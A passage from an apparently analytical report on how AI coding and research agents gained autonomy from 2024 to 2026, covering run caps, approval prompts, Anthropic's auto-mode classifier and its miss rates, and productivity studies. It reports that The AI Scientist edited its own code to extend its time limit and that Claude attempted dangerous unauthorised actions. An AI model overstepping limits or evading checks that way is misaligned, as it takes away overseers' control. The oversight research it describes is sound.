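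Anthropic's documentation, *Automate work with routines*, states that users get no approval prompts during a run. A new routine includes every outside service the user has connected to Claude, such as Slack, unless the user removes it. Claude can write to those services without asking, and whatever it does there appears under the user's name. By default, Claude can reach only common development sites and change only branches whose names begin with "claude/", but users can lift both limits.

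Anthropic also capped daily runs at 5 on its Pro plan, 15 on Max, and 25 on Team and Enterprise. A routine can repeat at most once an hour, so an hourly routine would run 24 times a day, which only the Team and Enterprise cap allows.

The cap does little as a safety limit, however. Organisations can pay for runs beyond it, and routines scheduled to run only once don't count towards it. It also limits how many runs start, but not how long each one lasts. Anthropic gives no reason for the cap, but it seems most likely meant to ration computing capacity. The company treats its other usage limits as commercial terms too. For example, its *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) raised the weekly allowance by 50% for about two months.

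Limits on how long a single run can last are rarer in these announcements. According to *Cortex Agents asynchronous API (General availability)* (2026), the data-storage company Snowflake set a six-hour limit on background runs of its Cortex agents, which work with a customer's data.

The table lists the main releases in order. All run lengths are the makers' own statements.

| Date | Product | What it could do unattended | Stated run length | Limit at launch |
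|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Cognition's Devin | Whole programming tasks | None | Sandbox; access by waiting list |
| February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Code | Little, since the user stayed involved | None | Approval of commands and edits |
| 10 May 2025 | Cursor's background agent | Several tasks in parallel | None | None stated; user could take over |
| 16 May 2025 | OpenAI's Codex (cloud) | Features, fixes and tests | 1 to 30 minutes | No internet during a task |
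| 19 May 2025 | GitHub's Copilot coding agent | Simple to moderately complex tasks | None | Own branches; trusted sites; independent approval |
| 20 May 2025 | Google's Jules | Fixes, tests and updates | None | Plan shown before changes |
| September 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Complex tasks with many steps | Over 30 hours | Depends on the product using the model |
| November 2025 | OpenAI's GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max | Large rewrites and long debugging | Over 24 hours, in internal tests | Writes only in the workspace; network off |
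| February 2026 | Cursor's long-running agents | Large features and rewrites | Examples of 25 to 52 hours | Approval of the plan |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Routines | Recurring jobs that start by themselves | None | 5, 15 or 25 runs a day; own branches; trusted sites |
| August 2026 | Snowflake's Cortex agents | Long jobs on company data | Up to 6 hours | Six-hour timeout |

Supervised work continued alongside background runs. In May 2026 GitHub (2026) added AI-written risk ratings and short explanations to the prompts that ask Copilot users in VS Code to confirm terminal commands. Anthropic kept manual approval as the default for interactive Claude Code sessions until August 2026. Some sellers now offer both supervised and background work in one place. Cursor, since renamed Grok Build, added a window for running many agents in parallel, on the user's own machine or in the cloud.

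### Agents for research

Companies that sell research agents moved in the same direction. In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released The AI Scientist, which came up with machine learning ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. Its developers had set a time limit on experiments. They reported that in some runs the system tried to extend the limit by editing its own code instead of making the experiment faster, so a limit that the agent could edit was not enough to cap its run time.

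OpenAI's Deep Research, released in February 2025, searched the web for 5 to 30 minutes before delivering a report. It mostly read and analysed, so it could do less damage than an agent that changes files. Edison Scientific, an offshoot of the non-profit FutureHouse, released Kosmos in November 2025. Its developers reported that it ran for up to 12 hours and, on average, read about 1,500 papers and executed 42,000 lines of code per run. Independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in its reports to be accurate, so anyone relying on a report has to check it for the roughly one in five statements that are wrong.

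In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to intervene.

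### The case for competition

The cluster of launches in May 2025 is the most obvious sign of competition. On 19 May, Willison (2025) remarked in *Jules* that everyone seemed to be releasing agents that submit pull requests. Neowin's *Microsoft takes on OpenAI Codex with the new GitHub Copilot coding agent* (2025) presented GitHub's product as a competitor to Codex, and VentureBeat described Jules in similar terms. Korevec introduced Jules as "not a co-pilot", which may have been a dig at GitHub.

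But conference dates explain much of the cluster. GitHub made its announcement at Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference, and Google made its announcement on the first day of its own, I/O. Neither company could have built its agent in response to Codex, which had come out only days before. Google had shown Jules the previous December, and GitHub had introduced an early version of its agent, Project Padawan, earlier in 2025. Rivalry might still have hurried the launches by weeks.

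Companies also advertised run length to customers. Bill Chen, an engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that the length of task an AI system can complete on its own is a "very good indicator" of its intelligence. If buyers agree, a seller that stops its agent after two hours will seem to have a weaker model, even if the cap is only a precaution. Within four months, companies claimed runs of 30 hours, 24 hours and a week. One would expect such claims from companies competing on run length, but they could also reflect models that improved at about the same time.

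The sellers give commercial reasons but say little about rivals. OpenAI promised that developers would move faster, and it expected delegating to several agents at once to become the standard way to write code. Pricing also gives sellers a motive to encourage long runs, which a monopolist would share. From June 2025, GitHub charged one "premium request" each time the Copilot agent called a model, so longer runs used more of a customer's allowance.

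Codex's internet access is a more telling case. GitHub's agent could reach a list of trusted sites when it launched on 19 May, and OpenAI offered internet access fifteen days later. OpenAI mentioned no new model with that change, so better capability probably doesn't explain it. OpenAI may have been matching GitHub or responding to users whose tasks kept failing because Codex couldn't download what it needed. If competition loosened this limit, it did so only partly. Users had to turn the access on, and in November OpenAI still recommended leaving it off because of the risk of prompt injection.

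Devin fits the competitive explanation less well, because its seller had the fewest direct rivals but offered one of the least supervised products, a year before the others. A start-up may need an unusual product to get noticed. That is also competitive pressure, but it differs from established firms dropping their limits one after another. Anthropic released a closely supervised agent almost a year after Devin, so Devin had not forced it to offer the same freedom. This was perhaps because Devin failed on six out of seven benchmark issues and was not much of a threat.

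### The case for better models

METR's time horizons are the best independent measure of what the models could do over this period. The estimates below are for a 50% success rate.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
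| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Claude Code was released alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in the agent's first year the horizon of Anthropic's models grew about twelvefold. Few people would leave an agent alone overnight if it fails half of its one-hour tasks. With a 12-hour horizon, an overnight run starts to make sense for some jobs, and companies would have had reason to offer it even without rivals.

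The measurements have serious limits. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from a little over two hours to more than three and a half, although the model had not changed. A correction that March lowered estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure became uninformative soon after sellers started to advertise runs of several days. To assess the risks of GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max, the model behind the 24-hour claim, METR supplemented its tests by analysing the model's written reasoning and using what OpenAI told it about the model's training and expected abilities.

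The horizons alone also don't explain the longest runs. In late 2025 companies claimed runs of 24 and 30 hours, when Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of a little over five hours. A model with a five-hour horizon would probably fail at a single day-long task. It could succeed if it divided the work into short pieces and tested each one, which is roughly what Cursor's planners, workers and judges did.

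Run length therefore depends on the software around a model as well as on the model itself. One of Cursor's customers gave the same bug-fix prompt to two agents running the same OpenAI model. The first, an ordinary agent on the customer's computer, fixed the bug fairly quickly. The second, a long-running agent, went on to fix similar bugs and write thorough tests. This is a single anecdote that Cursor chose to publish, but it suggests that a seller can lengthen runs without waiting for a better model.

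### Why the dates cannot settle it

Competitive pressure and improving models would lead to nearly the same launch dates. The leading laboratories' models improved at similar times, so several companies could have offered background runs at about the same time whether or not they were watching each other. Some rivals also use the same models. Cursor built its browser with a model from OpenAI, which sells a competing agent, and many of Cursor's customers use Anthropic's models. A new model can therefore make longer runs possible for several competitors on the same day.

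Competition may also have helped improve the models. OpenAI trained GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max specifically for long sessions, and it sells an agent that benefits from them. If competition contributed to that improvement, crediting the longer runs to the better model would understate competition's effect.

Announcements also cover only what companies released. A company that considered a looser setting and rejected it, or kept a limit despite customer complaints, usually had nothing to announce. The record therefore makes limits look less durable than they were.

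Changes that a company makes between model releases are more useful as evidence. Codex's internet access is one example, and GitHub's decision to make its agent available in every repository appears to be another. GitHub said it wanted to make the agent easier to start using, which suggests it made the change to win users rather than because the model had become more capable. It is unclear from that statement whether GitHub feared losing users to a rival or simply wanted more of them.

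## What users do with the limits they are given

Release dates are a poor guide to how much freedom agents have from day to day, because a seller can offer 30-hour runs that few customers start. Usage records are a better guide, and they can also help explain why a limit was loosened, because customers can change many of the limits themselves. If customers loosened a limit before the seller did, competition between sellers probably didn't cause the first loosening.

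### The longest turns

The most detailed records are in Anthropic's February 2026 study, which used two sources. The first was a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) from agents that other companies had built on Claude. This sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not tell which calls belonged to the same run. The second source was Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from beginning to end. For privacy reasons the researchers could not read customers' transcripts, so Claude classified them, for example by task complexity.

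The median turn in Claude Code stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th barely changed. Only the longest turns grew, with the 99.9th percentile nearly doubling to over 45 minutes by early January 2026. Anthropic considers the longest turns more revealing than the median because inexperienced users, who tend to give Claude less freedom, were joining quickly.

By these figures, a one-hour cap on run time would have cut short fewer than one turn in a thousand. A team would have lost little by adopting such a cap, unless its most valuable work fell in those few turns. But the figures cover only interactive sessions, not background runs or scheduled jobs, where a cap would matter more.

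Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It cites the growth of the longest turns and its own staff's use of Claude Code. From August to December 2025, the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If there is an overhang, a seller can offer longer runs without waiting for a better model, and the timing could then depend on competition.

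The evidence for an overhang is suggestive at best. Claude itself judged whether the staff's tasks had succeeded, and the models were improving over the same months. Short turns may also just mean that most jobs are small, such as renaming a function, and don't need a three-hour run.

In Anthropic's chart, the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. This is evidence against the idea that each new model lengthened turns at once, but it rules out less than it seems to. The chart shows a seven-day average, which spreads any sudden jump over a week. The rise also began in late September, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, so customers gradually adopting that one model could have produced much of the growth.

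Claude Code asked for approval by default throughout the months when its turns grew longer, so Anthropic can't have lengthened them by loosening that default. This also counts against one version of the competitive explanation. Users lengthened the turns by changing their own settings, trusting the agent more or giving it bigger jobs. But Anthropic was improving the product during those months, and competition may have sped up those improvements.

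From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that a doubling of users between January and mid-February changed the mix of sessions, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Neither explanation involves tighter limits. The newsletter Latent Space describes a rebound when Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February. If that is right, it is the kind of jump at a model release that Anthropic says is missing.

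### An outside measurement

Jellyfish Research, working from outside Anthropic, analyzed Claude Code telemetry up to late April 2026 and found a similarly shaped distribution of turn lengths. The median turn lasted one minute, the 95th percentile 8 minutes, the 99th 27 minutes and the 99.9th 94 minutes. The last figure is about twice Anthropic's, but the data come from later months and Jellyfish includes idle gaps in its turn times. Jellyfish also can't record turns as shorter than one minute, so its median doesn't show that typical turns had grown.

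Idle time makes some long runs look more autonomous than they were. Two agents in Jellyfish's sample had long runs but made few decisions without a person. One ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests and builds to finish, and the other checked on something every ten minutes and produced nothing.

Unlike Anthropic, Jellyfish found a jump with a new model. Under Claude Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile of run length held steady at 70 to 100 minutes. Under Opus 4.7, it started lower, rose above 150 minutes in the early weeks and settled near 90. Jellyfish takes this as a sign that the new model extended how long agents can run. But 90 minutes is within the older model's range, so the release may have only prompted a burst of experiments. After that, run length may have depended on the size of people's tasks and the speed of their test systems.

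Jellyfish also reports that in 83% of the longest turns, a person was active for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of turns in the shortest 90%. Much of this difference follows from the definition of a turn, since human input ends a turn and so nobody types for a long time during a long one.

The longest 0.1% of turns averaged 0.404 commits (saved changes to the code) each, about 20 times as many as the shortest 90%. They also lasted at least 94 times as long as the median turn, so they probably produced fewer commits per minute. Because they are so rare, they can account for only about 2% of all commits. In the spring of 2026, most of the code that reached these companies' projects through Claude Code still came from short turns. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that users mostly ran one or two agents at a time.

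### Approving less and interrupting more

With full auto-approval on, Claude Code acts without asking the user for permission. In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. These figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. The study therefore compares newcomers with unusually heavy users, some of whom may have wanted auto-approval from the start. Anthropic adds that everyone started out having to approve actions, so part of the trend may be people configuring the product to suit themselves.

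Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic thinks this is because newcomers check each action beforehand, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. It advises governments not to require approval of every action, because it expects such a requirement to create "friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic had an interest in this advice, since it released a replacement for that kind of approval about a month later.

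Interruptions rise partly because a person on auto-approval has to interrupt the agent to stop it, whereas a person who approves each action can just say no. People's reasons for interrupting also have little to do with danger. In 32% of cases they wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruptions keep the work on course, but they are weak evidence that somebody would have stopped a harmful command in time, since one may take only a second to run.

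Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic called these stops an important kind of oversight a month before it released auto mode, which discourages them.

Of the tool calls from other companies' agents, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. People were involved less often in hard tasks (67%), which were also the hardest to check afterwards, than in the simplest ones (87%). The figures for human involvement are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none.

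Users kept more control over planning than over execution. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, with twelve in typical expert sessions and five in novice sessions, so the people best able to judge the work also handed over more of it at a time.

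### How approval wore away in Claude Code

By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval before each action. Anthropic described this default as "purposefully conservative" and noted that it kept people from starting a large task and walking away. Users could write rules that let certain commands run without approval, or start a session in bypass mode, which turns off the prompts altogether. Anthropic recommended bypass mode only for isolated environments.

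In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts they saw. By August the figure was 97%. At those rates, refusals of the web shop's eighty prompts would fall from five or six to two or three. The company blames approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to prompts after seeing a long series of them. Refusals may also have fallen partly because better models proposed fewer bad actions. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they were still willing to refuse.

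The settings are stronger evidence, because people have to change them on purpose. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that amounted to nearly the same. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the last two figures are shares of all users or only of users with a rule, so between a quarter and a half of all users had given up most of the protection. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% had at some time used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

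All of this happened while approval was still the official default. Anthropic had made it possible to loosen the limit, but users did so themselves, as OpenAI's staff had done with their Python rule.

### The classifier becomes the default

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as an optional research preview. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead as before. For riskier ones, a classifier evaluates the user's messages and the proposed action, but not Claude's own explanations, so a persuasive justification can't affect the decision. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reasons about those actions. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude has to find another way. Auto mode also sets aside the user's broadest allow-rules, which restores a check for people who had switched off most of their approval prompts.

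Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders. It also missed nine of 52 real cases (17%) in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The company wrote that for somebody who carefully approves every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression". *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found a miss rate well above Anthropic's figure.

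Anthropic's staff adopted auto mode early. Willison quotes two of them as saying that almost everyone at the company uses it. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, wrote that he couldn't imagine going back to permission prompts, according to Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code’s auto mode on by default*. Among customers, the payroll company Gusto switched to auto mode because tired engineers were turning to bypass mode, and the classifier has refused at least once in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May. The driverless-vehicle company Nuro uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight and have pull requests ready by morning.

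On 7 August Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans a week later. Hall's *PSA* (2026), a notice on the technology site 9to5Mac, confirmed the switch on 14 August. Users who had chosen another default might get one prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reported that the mode stayed optional at first for Enterprise customers and those who reach Claude through cloud providers, to give administrators time to evaluate it. Anthropic planned to make it the default for these customers too within about a month.

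On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans. This extends the classifier from programmers to people who may never have seen a shell command. Anthropic had used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in its other products, but it notes that its published data cover only Claude Code. The evidence from coding applies only partly to the other apps, because a programmer can often undo a bad edit by restoring an earlier version of the code, but a user can't undo an email to the wrong client that way.

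### People against the classifier

Anthropic's main evidence for the safety of the new default is the trial with 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Approving the dangerous command did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier's rate stayed flat over a session, while the testers' fell to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. If the vendor did not place the command at random, part of that decline may reflect which testers got that far, since people who get through fifty prompts may click faster than others. Even so, the web shop's programmer has eighty prompts to answer and would reach the range where testers refused only about 5% of the commands.

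People caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. With these reviewers, keeping the prompts as a second check on top of the classifier would have added almost nothing.

The artificial setting could bias the result in either direction. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, but people who know they are being evaluated often try harder. The choice of command probably matters more. A harmful action in real work usually looks like a sensible next step, and an engineer who knows the project may see why it isn't one. The 52 real cases from March include actions that employees had themselves refused, so at least some reviewers were paying attention. Anthropic doesn't report what share of those cases humans caught, so we can't tell whether careful engineers would have caught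 more of them than the classifier did.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe the harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But nobody assigned users to a mode at random. If the safety systems flagged minor problems more often in auto mode, that would also lower its percentage without making it safer.

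A two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. Anthropic strengthened it in response to the successful ones, and Apollo then tried a separate set that Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The drop is good evidence that the classifier can improve, while it is harder to say that a tired programmer can.

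Anthropic commissioned or ran nearly all of these tests, and it benefits when customers leave agents running longer. It also says auto mode's users ship about 25% more pull requests. It has published unflattering numbers too, such as the 17%, but independent evidence would be more convincing.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, most of whom used Claude Code. Sixty-four percent of the developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

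In the survey, developers who gave an agent more autonomy tended to scrutinize its requests less before approving them. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely than those who didn't to approve requests without close review (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes in the code, however, were less likely to approve the most sensitive actions, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets, without close review.

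The data are all self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. Wu and colleagues began with 583 submissions and discarded nearly two-thirds, mostly because respondents had finished too fast. Still, unlike Anthropic, they had no product to sell, and they found the same inattention among users that Anthropic found.

### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) accept that people approve actions without thinking, but they blame the design of the agents. They argue that a user has to pursue their own goal while judging each action, following a plan with many steps and foreseeing side effects, and that the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. When decisions become routine, people judge quickly and don't easily switch to deliberate thought when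 an important prompt arrives.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that users' skill at overseeing agents fades over time, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. A programmer who has stopped writing payment code will find it harder to see what is wrong with an agent's upgrade of the payment library.

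Users' approvals may create a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate models partly on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count those approvals as success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends this. Those summaries and plans will make later users even less careful.

The first step has good support, including the testers' falling refusal rate. The evidence that agents cause lasting loss of skill is weaker. It comes partly from older kinds of automation, users' self-reports and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as a potential problem but do not show that it has affected any particular model.

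One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The reply is that these help, but a tired reader still has to understand the explanation, which may also create trust that the agent hasn't earned.

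Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by taking most of the decisions away from the person. Mitchell and colleagues would instead give the person fewer and better decisions. An agent could complete a logical unit of work before presenting it for review, and ask for explicit confirmation only before consequential steps. Employers could rotate reviewers, make them take breaks and stop rewarding them for volume. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers notice, which is close to what Anthropic did to its testers. A team that ran such tests regularly would know when its reviewers had stopped catching errors.

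The trial doesn't settle this disagreement, because it compared the classifier with the ordinary stream of prompts rather than with a better-designed review. Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests a better design could work. People disagree readily when they get one substantial question instead of eighty small ones, though a plan is also easier to argue with than a command. But competition may discourage such designs. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems that make them think harder, so a seller who asked more thought of users might lose customers to one who didn't.

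### Erosion first, then substitution

The argument for calling the whole change erosion is that a judgement by the seller's own model has replaced a person's informed consent. In March, the classifier missed about one in six of the real cases. It often has to infer what the user wanted, which the user already knows. The user also learns less about what the agent is doing and gets fewer questions from it. Auto mode allows longer runs, which give the classifier more actions to misjudge.

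The case for replacing approval prompts with a classifier starts with how far users had loosened the prompts by the summer of 2026. Many had written rules that let nearly every command through, and a quarter of sessions began with no prompts at all. In the trial, people let through 910 dangerous commands, while the classifier let through 116. At those rates, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions as an agent under human approval for the same number to succeed, or five times as many if the classifier missed 17%. The classifier also enforces some limits that prompts never did. For example, Anthropic designed it never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

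The new default therefore changed the protection in different ways for different people.

| Habit before August 2026 | Who checked a risky command | Effect of moving to auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt | An attentive person | Probably weaker |
| Approves out of habit | A person who catches few | Stronger |
| Has very broad allow-rules | Mostly nobody | Stronger, since auto mode sets those rules aside |
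| Works in bypass mode | Nobody | Stronger, but only if the user agrees to switch |

This evidence suggests that the erosion came before the August change and that users caused most of it. The change was largely a substitution, and probably an improvement for most users. It would be erosion for people who read every prompt, such as a research team that catches nine in ten dangerous actions. But such a team should test its vigilance with planted errors before relying on it, because most of the careful code reviewers in Wu and colleagues' survey admitted to approving some kinds of action without a close look.

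User demand seems to have been the immediate cause, because people were removing the prompts months before Anthropic changed the default. Sellers responded to that demand and also had commercial reasons of their own. Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, says that reviewing every command "becomes the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Branwen predicted much the same ten years earlier.

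Competition among users may still explain part of the demand. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 80% of respondents used agents mainly to finish tasks faster. Those who found it more demanding to monitor agents alongside other work were also more likely to say that other people's productivity with agents made them doubt their own way of working. A developer in that position has a reason to stop reading approval prompts even if every seller keeps them on by default.

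## Whether less supervised agents produce more

Research on AI and productivity seldom measures how an agent's autonomy settings affect a developer's output. Most studies compare people who use AI with people who don't, or the same people before and after they start. These studies provide little evidence about the difference in output between a programmer who answers an agent's permission prompts and one who leaves it running unattended, because both count as AI users.

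Two sources address this question more directly. Anthropic has published a figure about people who use auto mode, and a large study of GitHub developers separates agents that a person watches from agents that work alone.

### Anthropic's figure for auto mode

In its August announcement, Anthropic wrote that among its Team and Enterprise customers, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests. It gave no time period, sample size or method for this figure, and didn't make clear whether it compared these users with other people or with their own earlier output.

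Auto mode was optional at the time, so most of its users had chosen it or worked for an employer that had. People who give agents a lot of work see the most prompts and have the most reason to switch. Suppose half of a company's developers ship 20 pull requests a month and the other half ship 25, and only the busier half turns on auto mode. The developers using auto mode would then ship 25% more than the other developers even if it had no effect.

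The comparison could also understate auto mode's advantage, because many people outside auto mode had already avoided most permission prompts through bypass mode or broad allow-rules. The advantage over developers who approved every action might be larger than 25%.

Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. If both figures are right, that ninefold increase came with only a quarter more pull requests. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, told Vorwerck about an agent he started at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and returned three pull requests.

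### Agents that people watch and agents that work alone

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public records and Microsoft's data on who used its tools. It distinguishes three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. A synchronous agent, such as Claude Code on the developer's own machine, works while the developer watches and approves changes. An asynchronous agent, such as the cloud version of Codex, runs in the background.

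Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. They avoided non-adopters from the same months because many might have been using AI without leaving a public trace. They measured output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a percentage of what each developer had produced before.

Autocomplete raised commits by 36%, synchronous agents added another 109 percentage points, and asynchronous agents another 34. Together these make up the headline increase of about 180%, to 2.8 times the original output. Without asynchronous agents, the total would be about 2.45 times the original. Adding asynchronous agents, which work alone, therefore multiplies commits by about 1.14. The ratio differs for other measures.

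| Measure | Output without asynchronous agents (before AI = 1) | Output with them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 10.7 | 17.3 | 1.62 |
| Files changed | 3.4 | 3.9 | 1.16 |
| Commits | 2.45 | 2.8 | 1.14 |
| Pull requests | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.41 |
| Projects worked on | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.10 |
| Releases | 1.3 | Not measured | None |

The ratio for pull requests is high partly because background agents open one at the end of each job, while a developer who watches an agent may save the changes without one. If the web shop upgraded its payment library once with a watched agent and once overnight, it could get the same code but count a pull request only for the overnight version. Measuring agents by pull requests therefore tends to favour the less supervised ones.

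These ratios are only a rough guide to the effect of loosening a limit. They show what happened when developers added another tool, and developers chose whether to add it. Demirer and colleagues also count every commit by an asynchronous agent as a gain from that agent. If a developer gave it a job she would otherwise have done with Claude Code, the estimated effect of synchronous agents would shrink and the ratio would be too high. The two kinds of agent also overlap, since a person can start Claude Code and stop watching it.

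The gain from background agents also varied widely with how active developers already were. The agents added commits equal to 105% of earlier output for the least active quarter of developers, but only 7% for the most active quarter, who averaged about 20 commits a week. Leaving autocomplete aside, the output ratio in commits is about 1.33 for the least active group and 1.04 for the most active. A team of full-time engineers is probably closer to the most active group.

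Novelty inflates early results. In the first week after adoption, asynchronous agents produced more than five times as many commits as the developer had previously made in a week. The effect had shrunk to 34% by weeks 21 to 30. A team that tries an unrestricted agent for a week could therefore greatly overestimate the long-run gain.

The ratios may be higher today. The developers in the sample adopted their agents in 2025, when a cloud run of Codex typically lasted under half an hour. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out that November. Better models might help agents that work alone more than supervised ones, because nobody corrects their mistakes along the way.

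### From code to products

The 180% increase in commits came with only about 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The comparison is slightly unfair to background agents, which cannot publish releases themselves and so contribute nothing to the 30%. But the increases also shrink for synchronous agents alone, which raised lines changed by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what to ship. Suppose AI multiplies the earlier stage's output by A and human effort stays the same. The next stage's output then grows by a factor of

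(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how much the next stage depends on the earlier one. If θ is 0.5, a 1% increase in code raises the next stage's output by 0.5%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, a low value that makes ρ equal to −3.

If θ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. A company that removed every limit on how its agents write code would soon gain almost nothing more, unless it also changed what people do afterwards.

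Even the number of releases may overstate what customers received. Demirer and colleagues looked at the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. New apps became more common in the first three, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data don't show which, and they leave out software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

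### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests per engineer that were merged into the company's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

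The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The April figure is about three per active working day, as many as Zhou's agent produced overnight, although pull requests at different companies are hard to compare.

The 2.09 figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues' main estimate, which compares developers with coworkers in the same month, puts the gain from AI at 1.46 times. Two other methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

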